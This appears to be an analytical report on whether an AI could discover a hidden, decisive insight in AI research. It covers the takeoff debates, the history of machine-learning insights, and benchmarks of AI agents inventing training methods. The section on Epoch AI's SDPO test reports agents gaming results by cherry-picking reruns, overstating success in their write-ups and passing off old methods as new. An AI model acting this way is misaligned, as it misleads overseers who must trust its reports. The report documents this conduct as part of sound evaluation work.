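The skeptics calculated that a new AI would have an *M*/(*N*+*M*) chance of finding the insight, where *N* is the number of researcher-years people have already spent and *M* is the number the AI adds. They treated each past failure as a sign that the insight is hard to find, but a failure is a sign of this only if the attempt could have succeeded.

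If an idea shows its value only on a thousand modern chips, uninteresting results from a tiny version in 1990 are not evidence of how hard the idea is to find today. *N* should therefore restart from zero when adequate hardware arrives.

Say that this happened a year ago, and that 50,000 people have been in a position to find the insight since then, which is about the number of AI researchers that the economic model *GATE* assumes for the whole world. If an AI now adds 10,000 researcher-years, its chance is

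10,000 / (50,000 + 10,000) ≈ **17 percent**.

With *N* at a million, the same AI had only a 1 percent chance. The alternative prior that favors low discovery rates gives 9 percent instead of 17, which is still a big change.

The restart makes a large difference only if the hardware is very new, because the field has grown so quickly that ignoring its early decades hardly changes the total. If the hardware arrived six years ago, machine-learning authors have since put in about 210,000 researcher-years, and the AI's chance falls to 4.5 percent. With no restart, the lower estimate for all machine-learning authors is 290,000 researcher-years, and the chance is 3.3 percent.

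New hardware also helps people. On the same assumptions, the 50,000 researchers have a 50 percent chance of finding the insight in the coming year without AI. If the AI joins in, the chance rises to 55 percent, but the AI does only a sixth of the work and finds the insight first about 9 percent of the time. Given that the researchers missed it in the first year after the hardware arrived, the chance that they still haven't found it after ten years, working alone, is 50,000/500,000, or 10 percent. A decade-long oversight would therefore be unusual but not very surprising.

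There is also some tension between the restart and the hardware overhang. The longer hardware has been good enough, the more spare capacity there is for a sudden jump, but the larger *N*, the failed search, becomes. In 2008, Yudkowsky suspected that a desktop computer of the time, or maybe even one from 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a human's. He called this a very rough guess with no real numbers behind it. If he was right, people did almost all AI research when desktop computers were already powerful enough.

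Running a mind may take much less compute than discovering how to build one, so some of those years might not count. But Byrnes thinks a gaming chip would be enough for training too. Neither of them can rely heavily on the restart, so both need another explanation for why people keep missing the idea.

### Missing an idea that people could test

One explanation is that researchers concentrate on approaches that already work. Byrnes expects a new approach to struggle for attention and money until it can do things that language models can't, and language models can already do a lot. If only 5 percent of a million researcher-years went into unfashionable approaches, *N* falls to 50,000, and the chance that an AI adding 10,000 researcher-years would find the insight is again 17 percent.

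This assumes that the AI spends all its time on unfashionable approaches. If it divides its time as people do, only 500 of its 10,000 researcher-years go to them, and its chance is 500/50,500, or about 1 percent, the same figure the skeptics started with. Crowding among human researchers helps an AI only if the AI is less prone to it. Its owners could tell it to look elsewhere, but they could tell their human staff the same thing.

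Ideas that work only in combination seem more likely to be overlooked, because each part looks useless when tested alone and researchers have little reason to keep it. There are 161,700 ways to choose three techniques from 100 known ones. At one researcher-month per set, testing them all would take about 13,500 researcher-years, slightly more than the estimated 12,000 for all human work on frontier language models so far.

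Some economists model innovation with this kind of counting, and Yudkowsky complained in the 2008 debate that it is a poor account of where ideas come from. He has a point, since researchers don't pick combinations at random. Still, there are so many combinations that a field could search hard for years and leave most of them untried. AI may have an advantage because one model can be proficient in all hundred techniques, while most people specialize in a few.

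Other ideas fail in small experiments and succeed in large ones. Suppose a new method is half as efficient as the standard one in the smallest tests, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It matches the standard method at ten times the compute and is eight times as efficient at 10,000 times. Researchers who test it only at small scale will reasonably drop it. Byrnes notes that different kinds of model follow different curves as compute grows, as transformers and an older architecture called the LSTM did in a 2020 comparison.

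But an AI would run into the same problem. Unless it could tell from small experiments which methods would improve with scale, it would need large, expensive experiments, and its owners would have to choose between running those and training their next product.

### Would a weaker version come first?

Even if an insight stays hidden for years, it may not be decisive when somebody finds it. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that people usually find a slightly worse way to do something before they find the best one. A slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would already transform the economy and military power. Whoever found the last insight would then be competing against many systems nearly as good as their own. Tomasik had made a similar point about partial versions of general AI.

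Christiano turned this into a forecast. As Alexander reports it, world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At the time, output was doubling about every 25 years.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that the weaker version might exist and hardly matter. A system with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95 percent of the ability. A few made-up cases show how much depends on the way the insights combine:

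- If each insight adds the same amount of ability, 19 of them give 95 percent of the total.
- If each one doubles ability, 19 give 50 percent.
- If the last one multiplies ability by a thousand, the other 19 give 0.1 percent.
- If the system needs all 20 to work at all, 19 give nothing.

Yudkowsky's real examples included AlphaGo, which added little to existing AI technology but broke the trend in how well computers played Go. He also suggested that no earlier cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He argued that impact doesn't always increase in proportion to ability. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes most of the time.

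He was fairly careful not to overstate what the examples prove. They show that an almost complete design isn't necessarily almost as powerful as the complete one, so Christiano's conclusion does not follow automatically, but they don't show how often the last insight makes the biggest difference. Christiano answered that big, easy improvements are rare where many people are looking, and that large rewards attract many people. The Wright brothers could get ahead of everyone in aviation partly because early airplanes were worth so little that few others tried to build them.

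Christiano seems to have the better argument on this point, at least about language models, where thousands of well-paid researchers compete. His argument is much weaker for an approach that a few dozen people pursue with little money, and Byrnes expects the breakthrough to come from roughly that kind of approach. The disagreement was also less absolute than it sounds, because Christiano himself gave a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance, according to Alexander.

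### How the 2008 predictions held up

About fifteen years after the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, a detailed online review tried to score its predictions. The reviewer gave Yudkowsky credit for dismissing Cyc, the hand-built database of facts, but put Hanson slightly ahead overall.

Yudkowsky's predictions most relevant to a hidden insight were largely wrong. He expected algorithms to matter far more than hardware, but the compute that developers used for training doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and most of the progress depended on that growth. He also expected AI projects to use such different designs that an improvement would stay with the project that made it, but most of the field settled on the transformer, and a better transformer helps with text, speech and images alike. A shared design makes a decisive lead harder to keep, because competitors can use a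 leaked idea almost immediately.

The reviewer also leaned toward Hanson on whether progress comes from a few big insights or many small ones, but found the question hard to decide. The reviewer relied partly on a statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the language model GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in many small ways.

Critics objected to this argument in particular. One replied that the key idea of the transformer was very simple, and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in compute and the engineering needed to use it. Another imagined sending recent research papers back to 2008 without modern chips, and thought people would have made rapid progress with the computers they had. The same critic granted that people with modern chips but without the papers might have invented the methods anyway. A third doubted that predictions this vague could be scored, and compared them to astrology.

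The review makes a strong case that Yudkowsky underrated hardware. It is weaker evidence against hidden insights, because ideas that haven't been found can't be evaluated.

### What would count against a hidden insight

An undiscovered insight leaves no evidence that it exists. Each year that nobody finds it, someone who believes in it can say that it must be well hidden, so it matters what observations would change their mind.

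Byrnes accepts that if language models reach superintelligence through further improvements of the usual kind, he is wrong that they lack something essential. He expects to find out quite soon. A much more efficient method might still be undiscovered, but it would matter less by then. A working theory of the cortex would also test the argument, because finding thousands of specialized mechanisms there would remove the best evidence for a simple core.

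A long and unsuccessful search by AI would also be evidence against a decisive insight. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that one exists would have reason to lower that estimate if AI spent a million researcher-years looking for it and failed.

1. If there is no insight, the search was certain to fail.
2. If there is one, the chance of failure was N/(N+M). With *N* at 50,000, this is 50,000/1,050,000, or about 5 percent.
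3. The chance that the insight exists therefore falls from 50 percent to 0.048/(1 + 0.048), or about **5 percent**.

With *N* at a million, the chance of failure was 50 percent, and a failure would lower the belief only to 33 percent. People who restart the count because the hardware is new should therefore change their minds much faster if AI finds nothing. The test would be fair only if the AI spent most of that time on unfashionable ideas and had enough compute to try them at a large scale.

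## How long past machine-learning insights went unfound or unused

History can help decide between these arguments. If researchers usually found good ideas soon after the hardware could support them, and most were small, the skeptics are probably right. If large ideas often went unnoticed for years, a new AI has a better chance of finding one.

Three dates matter for each past insight: when a well-equipped laboratory first had the hardware to run an experiment showing the benefit, when somebody first published the idea, and when most of the field began to use it. The publication dates below are fairly firm, but the hardware dates are our own estimates, and some could be off by several years.

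### Eight insights and their dates

**Backpropagation** works out how each number in a network should change. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying calculation in 1970 as a general way to compute derivatives, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation famous in 1986. Training a network on the classic toy problem takes a few hundred passes through four examples, with perhaps a hundred arithmetic operations per example. That comes to roughly 200,000 operations, which would take a few seconds on a mainframe from the early 1960s.

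**Rectified linear units** replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Neural networks need a nonlinear function like this between layers. For decades most researchers used S-shaped curves, which flatten at both ends and leave deep networks with very little signal to learn from. Kunihiko Fukushima used rectification in a model of vision in 1969. By 1989 researchers were training networks to read handwritten digits and could have compared the two functions by changing a line of code, but rectification became standard only after 2012.

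**Convolutional networks on graphics processors** combine a network that detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image with chips that do many simple calculations at once. A Microsoft team published the combination in 2006. The field switched to it after AlexNet, trained on two gaming cards, easily won an image-recognition contest in 2012.

**Residual connections** (2015) add a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction. They let people train image networks with 152 layers instead of about 20.

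**Attention** (2014) weights the other words in a text by their relevance to the current one. The **transformer** (2017) relies on attention instead of processing text step by step, as the LSTM did. Most language researchers used the LSTM architecture before the transformer.

**Compute-optimal scaling** is a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that favored big models too strongly. Developers usually keep such settings close to optimal, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that this mistake lasted until 2022, when the DeepMind team behind the model Chinchilla corrected it.

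**Reinforcement learning on checkable answers** has a model attempt problems and strengthens whatever led to correct solutions. STaR, a simple version for language models, appeared in 2022. OpenAI demonstrated the gains from a stronger version with o1 in 2024, and other companies followed within months.

**Muon** evens out each adjustment to a network so that a few directions don't dominate. Cunningham and Shetty date it to October 2024. Developers of several large models have since adopted it, and PyTorch, the standard software library for building neural networks, now includes it. The original test ran for 25 minutes on eight modern chips and used a few times 10¹⁸ operations, about as many as training the smaller of the first transformers took in 2017.

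In the table, "years unfound" is the time from when adequate hardware became available to publication. "Years unused" is the time from publication to wide use, or from when adequate hardware became available if that was after publication.

| Insight | Hardware good enough | First published | Wide use | Years unfound | Years unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | about 1962 | 1970 | 1986 | 8 | 16 |
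| Rectified linear units | about 1989 | 1969 | 2012 | 0 | 23 |
| Convolutional networks on graphics processors | about 2005 | 2006 | 2012 | 1 | 6 |
| Residual connections | about 2012 | 2015 | 2016 | 3 | 1 |
| Attention and the transformer | about 2012 | 2014, 2017 | 2018 | 5 | 1 |
| Compute-optimal scaling | about 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | about 2020 | 2022 | 2025 | 2 | 3 |
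| Muon | about 2017 | 2024 | 2025 | 7 | 1 |

The claim that researchers can overlook a powerful idea for a decade after adequate hardware arrives has some support, since this happened with backpropagation and rectified linear units. But both cases are old, and none of the five insights from 2015 or later took more than eight years to go from adequate hardware to wide use.

### Ideas nobody had and ideas nobody used

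Researchers also now start using good ideas much sooner after publication, so most of the delay comes before anyone has the idea. The three oldest insights went a total of 9 years before anyone had the idea and another 45 years between publication and use. For the five newer ones, the totals are 19 years and 7 years.

An AI should be able to find neglected ideas much more easily than it can discover new ones, since it can read far more papers than any person and doesn't have to invent anything. Some neglected ideas probably remain. Cunningham and Shetty describe a pattern of shortcuts between layers that computer-vision researchers introduced in 2015. Nobody used it in the speedrun for small language models until November 2024, when it cut training time by 8 percent.

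Testing many such ideas on a small scale would be cheap. A test that uses eight chips for 25 minutes takes about 3.3 chip-hours, which costs about $8 if a chip rents for $2.50 an hour. At that price, testing 10,000 neglected ideas would cost about $83,000, and trying each one ten times to give it a fair chance would still cost less than a million dollars. People could do this too, but someone would have to write the code for all 10,000 ideas, and cheap AI labor would help with that.

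The transformer is the best example of a large idea that nobody had, even though earlier hardware was probably fast enough to show its advantage. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compares how much training compute small transformers and LSTMs needed to reach the same score. In runs of about 10¹⁵ operations, a modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. If a gaming card from 2012 managed half a trillion useful operations a second, it could have finished the transformer run in 33 minutes and the matching LSTM run in about four and a half hours. The 2017 design, without later refinements, would have had a smaller advantage, but probably still a visible one.

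However, a researcher in 2012 would have needed several other inventions to build the transformer. It uses attention (2014), the optimizer Adam (2014), residual connections (2015) and a technique for keeping a layer's outputs in a steady range (2016). Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with an older optimizer unless they processed the text in small batches. Researchers put the transformer together about a year after the last of these inventions appeared.

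Each main part of the transformer, the largest known insight in language modeling, was useful by itself, which is why the parts were available. This counts somewhat against one explanation for hidden insights, that the parts of a powerful combination look useless when researchers test them alone. Such combinations could still exist.

### How much effort the delays represent

Ten years of a tiny field's attention is very different from ten years of today's. niplav's growth rates, which produced the earlier estimate for everyone in AI since 1956, allow a rough conversion from years to researcher-years:

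- The 24 years before backpropagation came into wide use contained about 8,000 researcher-years.
- The 23 years in which people could have tested rectified linear units but mostly did not use them contained about 65,000.
- The five years in which the transformer went unfound contained about 70,000.
- The seven years in which Muon went unfound contained about 440,000.

With about 190,000 researchers, as in 2025, the field puts in 8,000 researcher-years in about 15 days and 70,000 in less than five months. An idea as hard to notice as backpropagation or the transformer is therefore unlikely to go unfound for a decade now. This seems to be the skeptics' strongest historical argument.

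The Muon optimizer is the strongest evidence against the argument that so much past research must have left few insights to find. It was a fairly general improvement that required few resources, yet the AI field missed it through 440,000 researcher-years of work. Most of those researchers were not trying to improve optimizers. But somebody found Muon about five months after the speedrun began, which suggests that the field had lacked a focused search with a clear score. If so, a large total of past effort is weak evidence that few insights remain in areas where nobody has set up such a search. But Muon was worth only a 26 percent speedup. It shows that people can overlook a small insight for a long time, and we can't assume the same of a large one, which more people would notice by accident.

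### How large single insights have been

In an early attempt to measure software progress, Katja Grace in 2013 compared gains from better algorithms with gains from better hardware in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes Grace's conclusion that the gains from algorithms had been about 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware, and that improvements tended to be incremental and fairly smooth. Grace regarded the estimates as optimistic, because people tend to measure the problems that are improving fastest.

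Progress in other fields of computing is far less even. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports an analysis of how algorithms for large problems improved over several decades. Nearly half of the algorithm classes barely improved, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average.

The compute needed to train an image-recognition network to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, according to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Residual connections were introduced in the middle of that period. They probably account for much less than the full 44-fold reduction, and they cannot account for more unless other changes made training less efficient. However, this measure undervalues residual connections, because their main benefit was to make much better networks possible.

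Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which ideas account for progress in language models between 2012 and 2023. They started from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that training had become about 22,000 times as efficient over that period.

1. They took a small transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the model keeps track of word order. Most changes were worth less than a factor of two. All the improvements since the LSTM came to 7.9-fold together, although multiplying the separate results would have given 21.7-fold, because the improvements partly overlap.
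2. They trained several sizes of transformer and LSTM to see whether the gap changed with compute. It grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the range they tested. A transformer without the later refinements improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one, so those refinements bring roughly the same gain at any scale.
3. They extended these curves to the scale of a large 2023 training run, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, and calculated the gain from the corrected scaling rule mathematically.

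Their reconstruction gives a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. Because efficiency gains multiply, logarithms divide the credit fairly. The transformer's 352-fold gain, for instance, has a share of ln(352)/ln(3,360), or 72 percent.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Corrected scaling rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

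This is evidence against the view that all progress comes from many small insights. One idea accounted for most of the progress, and its share would be even larger than in the table if the scaling rule, which corrects a mistake, were not counted as an idea.

The extrapolation is a serious weakness, however, because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an earlier version of the work, calls it heroic to extend such results across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. But their 77-fold estimate for 2017 compute levels needs a much shorter extrapolation, and it is not far from the 20- to 60-fold of earlier work. The transformer was clearly a very large improvement, even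 if 352-fold is too high.

They also ran no experiments on data. Epoch AI's author, giving a personal view, thinks better data may explain most software progress. Companies have moved from raw web pages to text they filter heavily or generate with other models. In one early case of training a small model to imitate a larger one, developers kept 97 percent of the ability with 3 percent of the compute. Much of this work looks like Hanson's thousands of small insights. If better data does explain most software progress, the transformer's share of the total is smaller than 72 percent, though its absolute contribution stays the same.

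The speedrun gives a very different distribution of improvement sizes. Cunningham and Shetty report that training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.4 over 77 records, so the average record was about 4.6 percent faster than the one before. Muon accounts for about 7 percent of the total gain on a log scale. But every entry aims for the same modest score, which takes very little compute to reach, so the speedrun would not capture most of the value of an idea like the transformer, whose benefit grows with compute.

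### When the size of an insight depends on the date

If an idea's benefit grows with compute, no single number can describe that benefit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example about mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word. The design might give a 1.1-fold gain in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and a fourfold gain in one of 10²⁵. Someone who measured the benefit only after training runs had grown would credit the idea with a gain that came mostly from the extra chips.

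Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline can distort a trend. They consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use mixture of experts. The efficiency of these models grows by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer.

This matters because a project that found a hidden insight would have to use the chips it already had. The insight might give a 350-fold gain after six more years of building data centers but only a 20-fold gain when first found. Davidson thinks the distortion is small in companies' internal figures, since they probably compare models only months apart. In his example, correcting for a year's growth in compute lowers the measured gain from about threefold to 2.5-fold.

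The $8 tests would also reject any idea that makes small models worse and large ones better, a possibility that Gundlach and colleagues raise too. The mistaken scaling rule arose partly because small experiments gave a misleading picture of large ones. So the neglected ideas that an AI could find most cheaply are mostly those with similar benefits at every scale, and historically those benefits have been small.

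### What an insight is worth in years

How many years of ordinary progress an insight equals depends on how fast that progress is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability. They used three families of models, each with a constant training recipe, to estimate how much ability rises with compute alone. They then estimated how much of the improvement in frontier models was left unexplained by compute. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

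That is close to the rate used in the earlier conversion, which equated a tenfold insight with about 15 months of average progress (ln(10)/ln(6) ≈ 1.3 years). A hundredfold insight equals twice that, about 2.6 years.

Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold a year, mainly because the three families' results for compute differ so much. Other estimates also vary widely. Epoch AI's author guesses about tenfold a year, while *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold for models that match an ability others have already reached. If ordinary progress is faster, any given insight saves less time.

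| Ordinary progress per year | Tenfold insight | Hundredfold insight | Transformer at 2023 scale (352-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (older estimate for 2012 to 2023) | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 5.6 years |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's author) | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold (top estimate for catching up) | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.4 years |

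The transformer brought a gain of between 20-fold and 77-fold when it appeared. At the rate of 2.8-fold a year for that period, this equals about three to four years of ordinary progress. So at least one insight in the past decade was nearly large enough to be decisive.

The transformer did not give Google a decisive lead, because Google's researchers published it and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. A company that made such a discovery today would be much more likely to keep it secret, so the transformer's history is better evidence of how big insights can be than of how long a lead would last.

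Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is a more recent test case. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on figures that Kaplan released, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of ability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5, which was better at predicting text, scored 137. The difference between GPT-4o and o1 therefore came mostly from what OpenAI did after the first stage.

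On Ho and colleagues' scale, the same two models are 0.51 units apart, and the frontier has been rising by 0.55 units a year. The change was worth about 11 months of total progress, including progress from more compute. By their central conversion, it was equivalent to using about 20 times as much training compute, or 13 to 70 times depending on the model family. Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate estimate of 10 times and add that such models cost more to run.

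Even so, progress stayed close to the earlier trend. Ho and colleagues calculate that extending that trend in September 2024, just before these models arrived, would have only slightly underestimated the following year's progress. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, seemed to catch up with o1 within months. This is decent evidence that an insight with a roughly tenfold to twentyfold gain can spread among competitors before any of them gets far ahead.

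### Recent progress and the role of new ideas

Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan, whose team published the mistaken scaling rule in 2020, is now Anthropic's chief science officer and can see training data that outsiders cannot. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made a similar statement on the same day.

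Ho and colleagues' figures suggest a more even split. With compute held constant, better software would have raised ability by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the frontier's 0.55-unit gain. But their range for software alone, 0.1 to 0.5 units, is wide enough to include Kaplan's view.

Anthropic also disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Old ideas like the transformer become more valuable as training runs grow, but if the runs have not grown much, this effect cannot explain much of the recent progress. In that case, the cause must be something newer, probably better data and more reinforcement learning. It is unclear from Kaplan's statement whether the progress came from a few large ideas or many small ones.

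Forethought cites evidence that large gains from single changes made after the first stage of training are fairly common. These gains are often equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally to about a hundredfold increase. But they apply to particular kinds of task, so a hundredfold gain in mathematics alone would help an AI project much less than a hundredfold gain across all tasks.

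### The insights that are missing from the record

The table includes only insights that somebody eventually found. It cannot include an idea that has been testable since 1995 but that nobody has had yet, and leaving out such ideas makes the typical delay look shorter than it is.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 200 insights become testable in the same year. People have a 50 percent chance each year of finding any one of the first hundred, and a 2 percent chance for each of the other hundred. After ten years:

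1. People have found nearly all of the easy insights and about 18 of the hard ones.
2. A historian who studies these 118 discoveries calculates an average delay of about 2.5 years.
3. The true average for all 200 is 26 years, because a hard insight takes 50 years on average.
4. About 82 insights are still missing, and nothing in the historian's data reveals them.

A historian who looked only at the insights found so far would conclude that people find them quickly, but that would be true only of the easy ones. The short delays since 2012 likewise reflect only the easy insights. They also look short partly because an insight that first became possible in 2015 but takes 20 years to find would still be missing today.

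The sizes of the eight insights are just as unrepresentative, though the errors run in both directions. The insights are on the list because they turned out to matter, so they are larger than a typical discovery. But companies keep many of their recent improvements secret, so the list may also leave out some large ones.

Independent rediscovery partly gets around the problem. If two groups search separately and keep finding the same insights, probably few insights of the kind they can find are left. Suppose each group finds ten insights and five are the same. A method biologists use to estimate fish populations puts the total at 10 × 10/5, or 20. The groups have found 15 between them, so about five remain.

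Several people worked out backpropagation separately, and residual connections followed a similar design, highway networks, by a few months. Such overlap makes it less likely that many ideas of the same kind are still undiscovered. But AI researchers read the same papers and follow the same fashions, so their discoveries overlap more than those of truly separate groups would. An estimate of how many ideas remain, if based on this overlap, would miss most of those outside the fashion.

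## Controlled tests of whether AI agents can invent training methods

The historical record covers only how people have searched for ideas about building AI. Several groups have tried to measure directly whether AI would search any better. They give an AI agent (a model that writes code, runs it and decides what to try next) some chips and a few days, and ask it to improve part of the process for training models.

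Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 covered about four-fifths of the distance to the human record in a test that rewarded a long series of small improvements. It made almost no progress in another test, which required one good new method.

### Looking for a method that people had just found

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the most direct test so far of whether AI can rediscover a human invention. Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO is used in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each got 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip) and no internet access. Their task was to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one.

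Each agent's score was the share of SDPO's improvement over the existing method that the agent's own method achieved. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent whose method scored 51.5 would get 15 percent. An agent didn't have to find SDPO itself, since an equally good method would also have counted.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method initially appeared to get 35 percent, but it slowed training considerably. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, Sol's got 15 percent. Sol also seems to have copied older methods instead of inventing one. Fable 5 got 2 percent, which is effectively no improvement.

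Both models' write-ups overstated the work's success. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best result. Training involves some randomness, so this makes a useless method look useful. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average. In the made-up example, that is 15 percent of SDPO's gain without any improvement in the method. Epoch AI excluded such gains from its figures.

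According to Owen and Bye, Fable 5 wrote while working that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention reruns at all. Both agents also presented old or ineffective mechanisms as new. Misleading reports like these would be a problem for any plan to run huge numbers of AI researchers, because people would have to check each claimed discovery, and the frontier companies have only a few thousand people to do it.

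### Why the newer models' higher scores mean little

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch AI finished its report. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of remembering it. Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account of the work, but it had searched the starting code for that name.

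Astra's score measures memory and engineering more than invention. Even so, no model matched the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 fell short of the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

These follow-up runs make the original failure harder to interpret. An agent that can't get SDPO to work even when given the paper could easily have a good idea of its own, implement it badly and discard it. The main obstacle may be implementing ideas rather than coming up with them. If so, the rate of discovery could rise quite quickly as agents get better at engineering, which is where AI has been improving fastest. Owen and Bye expect progress, and think recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have done.

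### How much can one failure show?

Epoch AI compared the agents with a human success rather than with human researchers in general. Many teams were looking for better post-training methods at the time, and most did not come up with SDPO. If 100 teams looked and one succeeded, a typical team had about a 1 percent chance, and an equally good agent would fail the test about 99 times out of 100.

Whether an agent is as good as a typical team matters little for finding hidden insights, though, because an AI company can run many agents. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the price used earlier for small tests, an attempt that takes 3,000 GPU-hours costs $7,500, so a hundred attempts would cost $750,000. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of finding such an insight, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. But if the agents all missed the same ideas, later attempts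 would add almost nothing to the first.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) takes five papers that major conferences had singled out, removes the method each one proposed, and keeps the data, the scoring code and the older methods for comparison. The five papers yield 39 smaller tasks. An agent must form its own hypotheses and try to beat strong human results.

Five papers is still a small sample. An agent with a 10 percent chance of matching any given paper would fail on all five 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). A test would need 29 papers to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. A test with a single target, such as Epoch AI's, can therefore show that agents don't reliably match recent human inventions, but it can't rule out occasional success, which would be enough to find an insight that humans have missed.

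### Many small gains on a speedrun

A speedrun is much better suited to an agent, because the score is exact and each attempt takes little compute. The company Prime Intellect used the optimizer version of the public contest that produced Muon. Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters, and the recipe that needs the fewest steps wins. A step is one round of adjustments to the model's numbers. Contestants can change the optimizer and its settings but not the model.

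In August 2026, Prime Intellect ran 18 models a total of 153 times for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. Each run had eight chips and no internet access, and the longest lasted more than a week. The agents started from a training recipe that took 3,290 steps, while the best result claimed by humans was 2,600 steps. The agents knew that a better recipe existed but not what was in it.

| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human claim |
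|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Small differences in this table don't show that one model is better than another, because two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after a day. Prime Intellect also usually launched three runs and continued the most promising one. But Fable 5's lead is much too large to be due to this kind of luck.

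The improvement is also real, because the rules made it very hard to set a record by luck. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times with fixed random starting points, and the average had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. Prime Intellect introduced such rules after agents in earlier experiments had exploited the statistics. If AI agents tested 10,000 worthless ideas, about ten would still pass a threshold like this. Retesting those ten would take very little compute here, but a lot if each test took 3,000 GPU-hours.

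Fable 5's gain is modest in absolute terms. It cut training from 3,290 steps to 2,726, a 21 percent speedup, compared with 27 percent for the claimed human result. At the sixfold annual rate of software progress used earlier, this equals a little over a month of progress if the recipe helps equally in large training runs. Prime Intellect isn't strongly convinced that it would. Progress also slowed, as Fable 5 closed 41 percent of the gap in one day but needed more than a week to double that.

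None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. All the successful ingredients resembled published ones, and nearly every model found the same ingredients. The best models stood out for how carefully they experimented. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run or blamed it for failures caused by their own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Opus 5 set a new record by returning to a setting it had tuned before.

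When Fable 5 could no longer gain anything by changing one thing at a time, it started to test pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together. Such combinations seem to be among the ideas that human researchers are most likely to overlook. Fable 5's pairs were adjustments to a known recipe, so they were worth very little compared with a decisive insight, but the agent searched for them systematically and found some.

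An experiment by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, shows that a theoretical improvement does not always improve training. Muon's standard calculation evens out each adjustment only roughly, leaving its strength in different directions between 68 and 113 percent of the target. Kimi K3 found constants that brought the strength within 0.1 percent of the target in an exact calculation, but training with them went slightly worse.

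### Why other speedrun tests look worse

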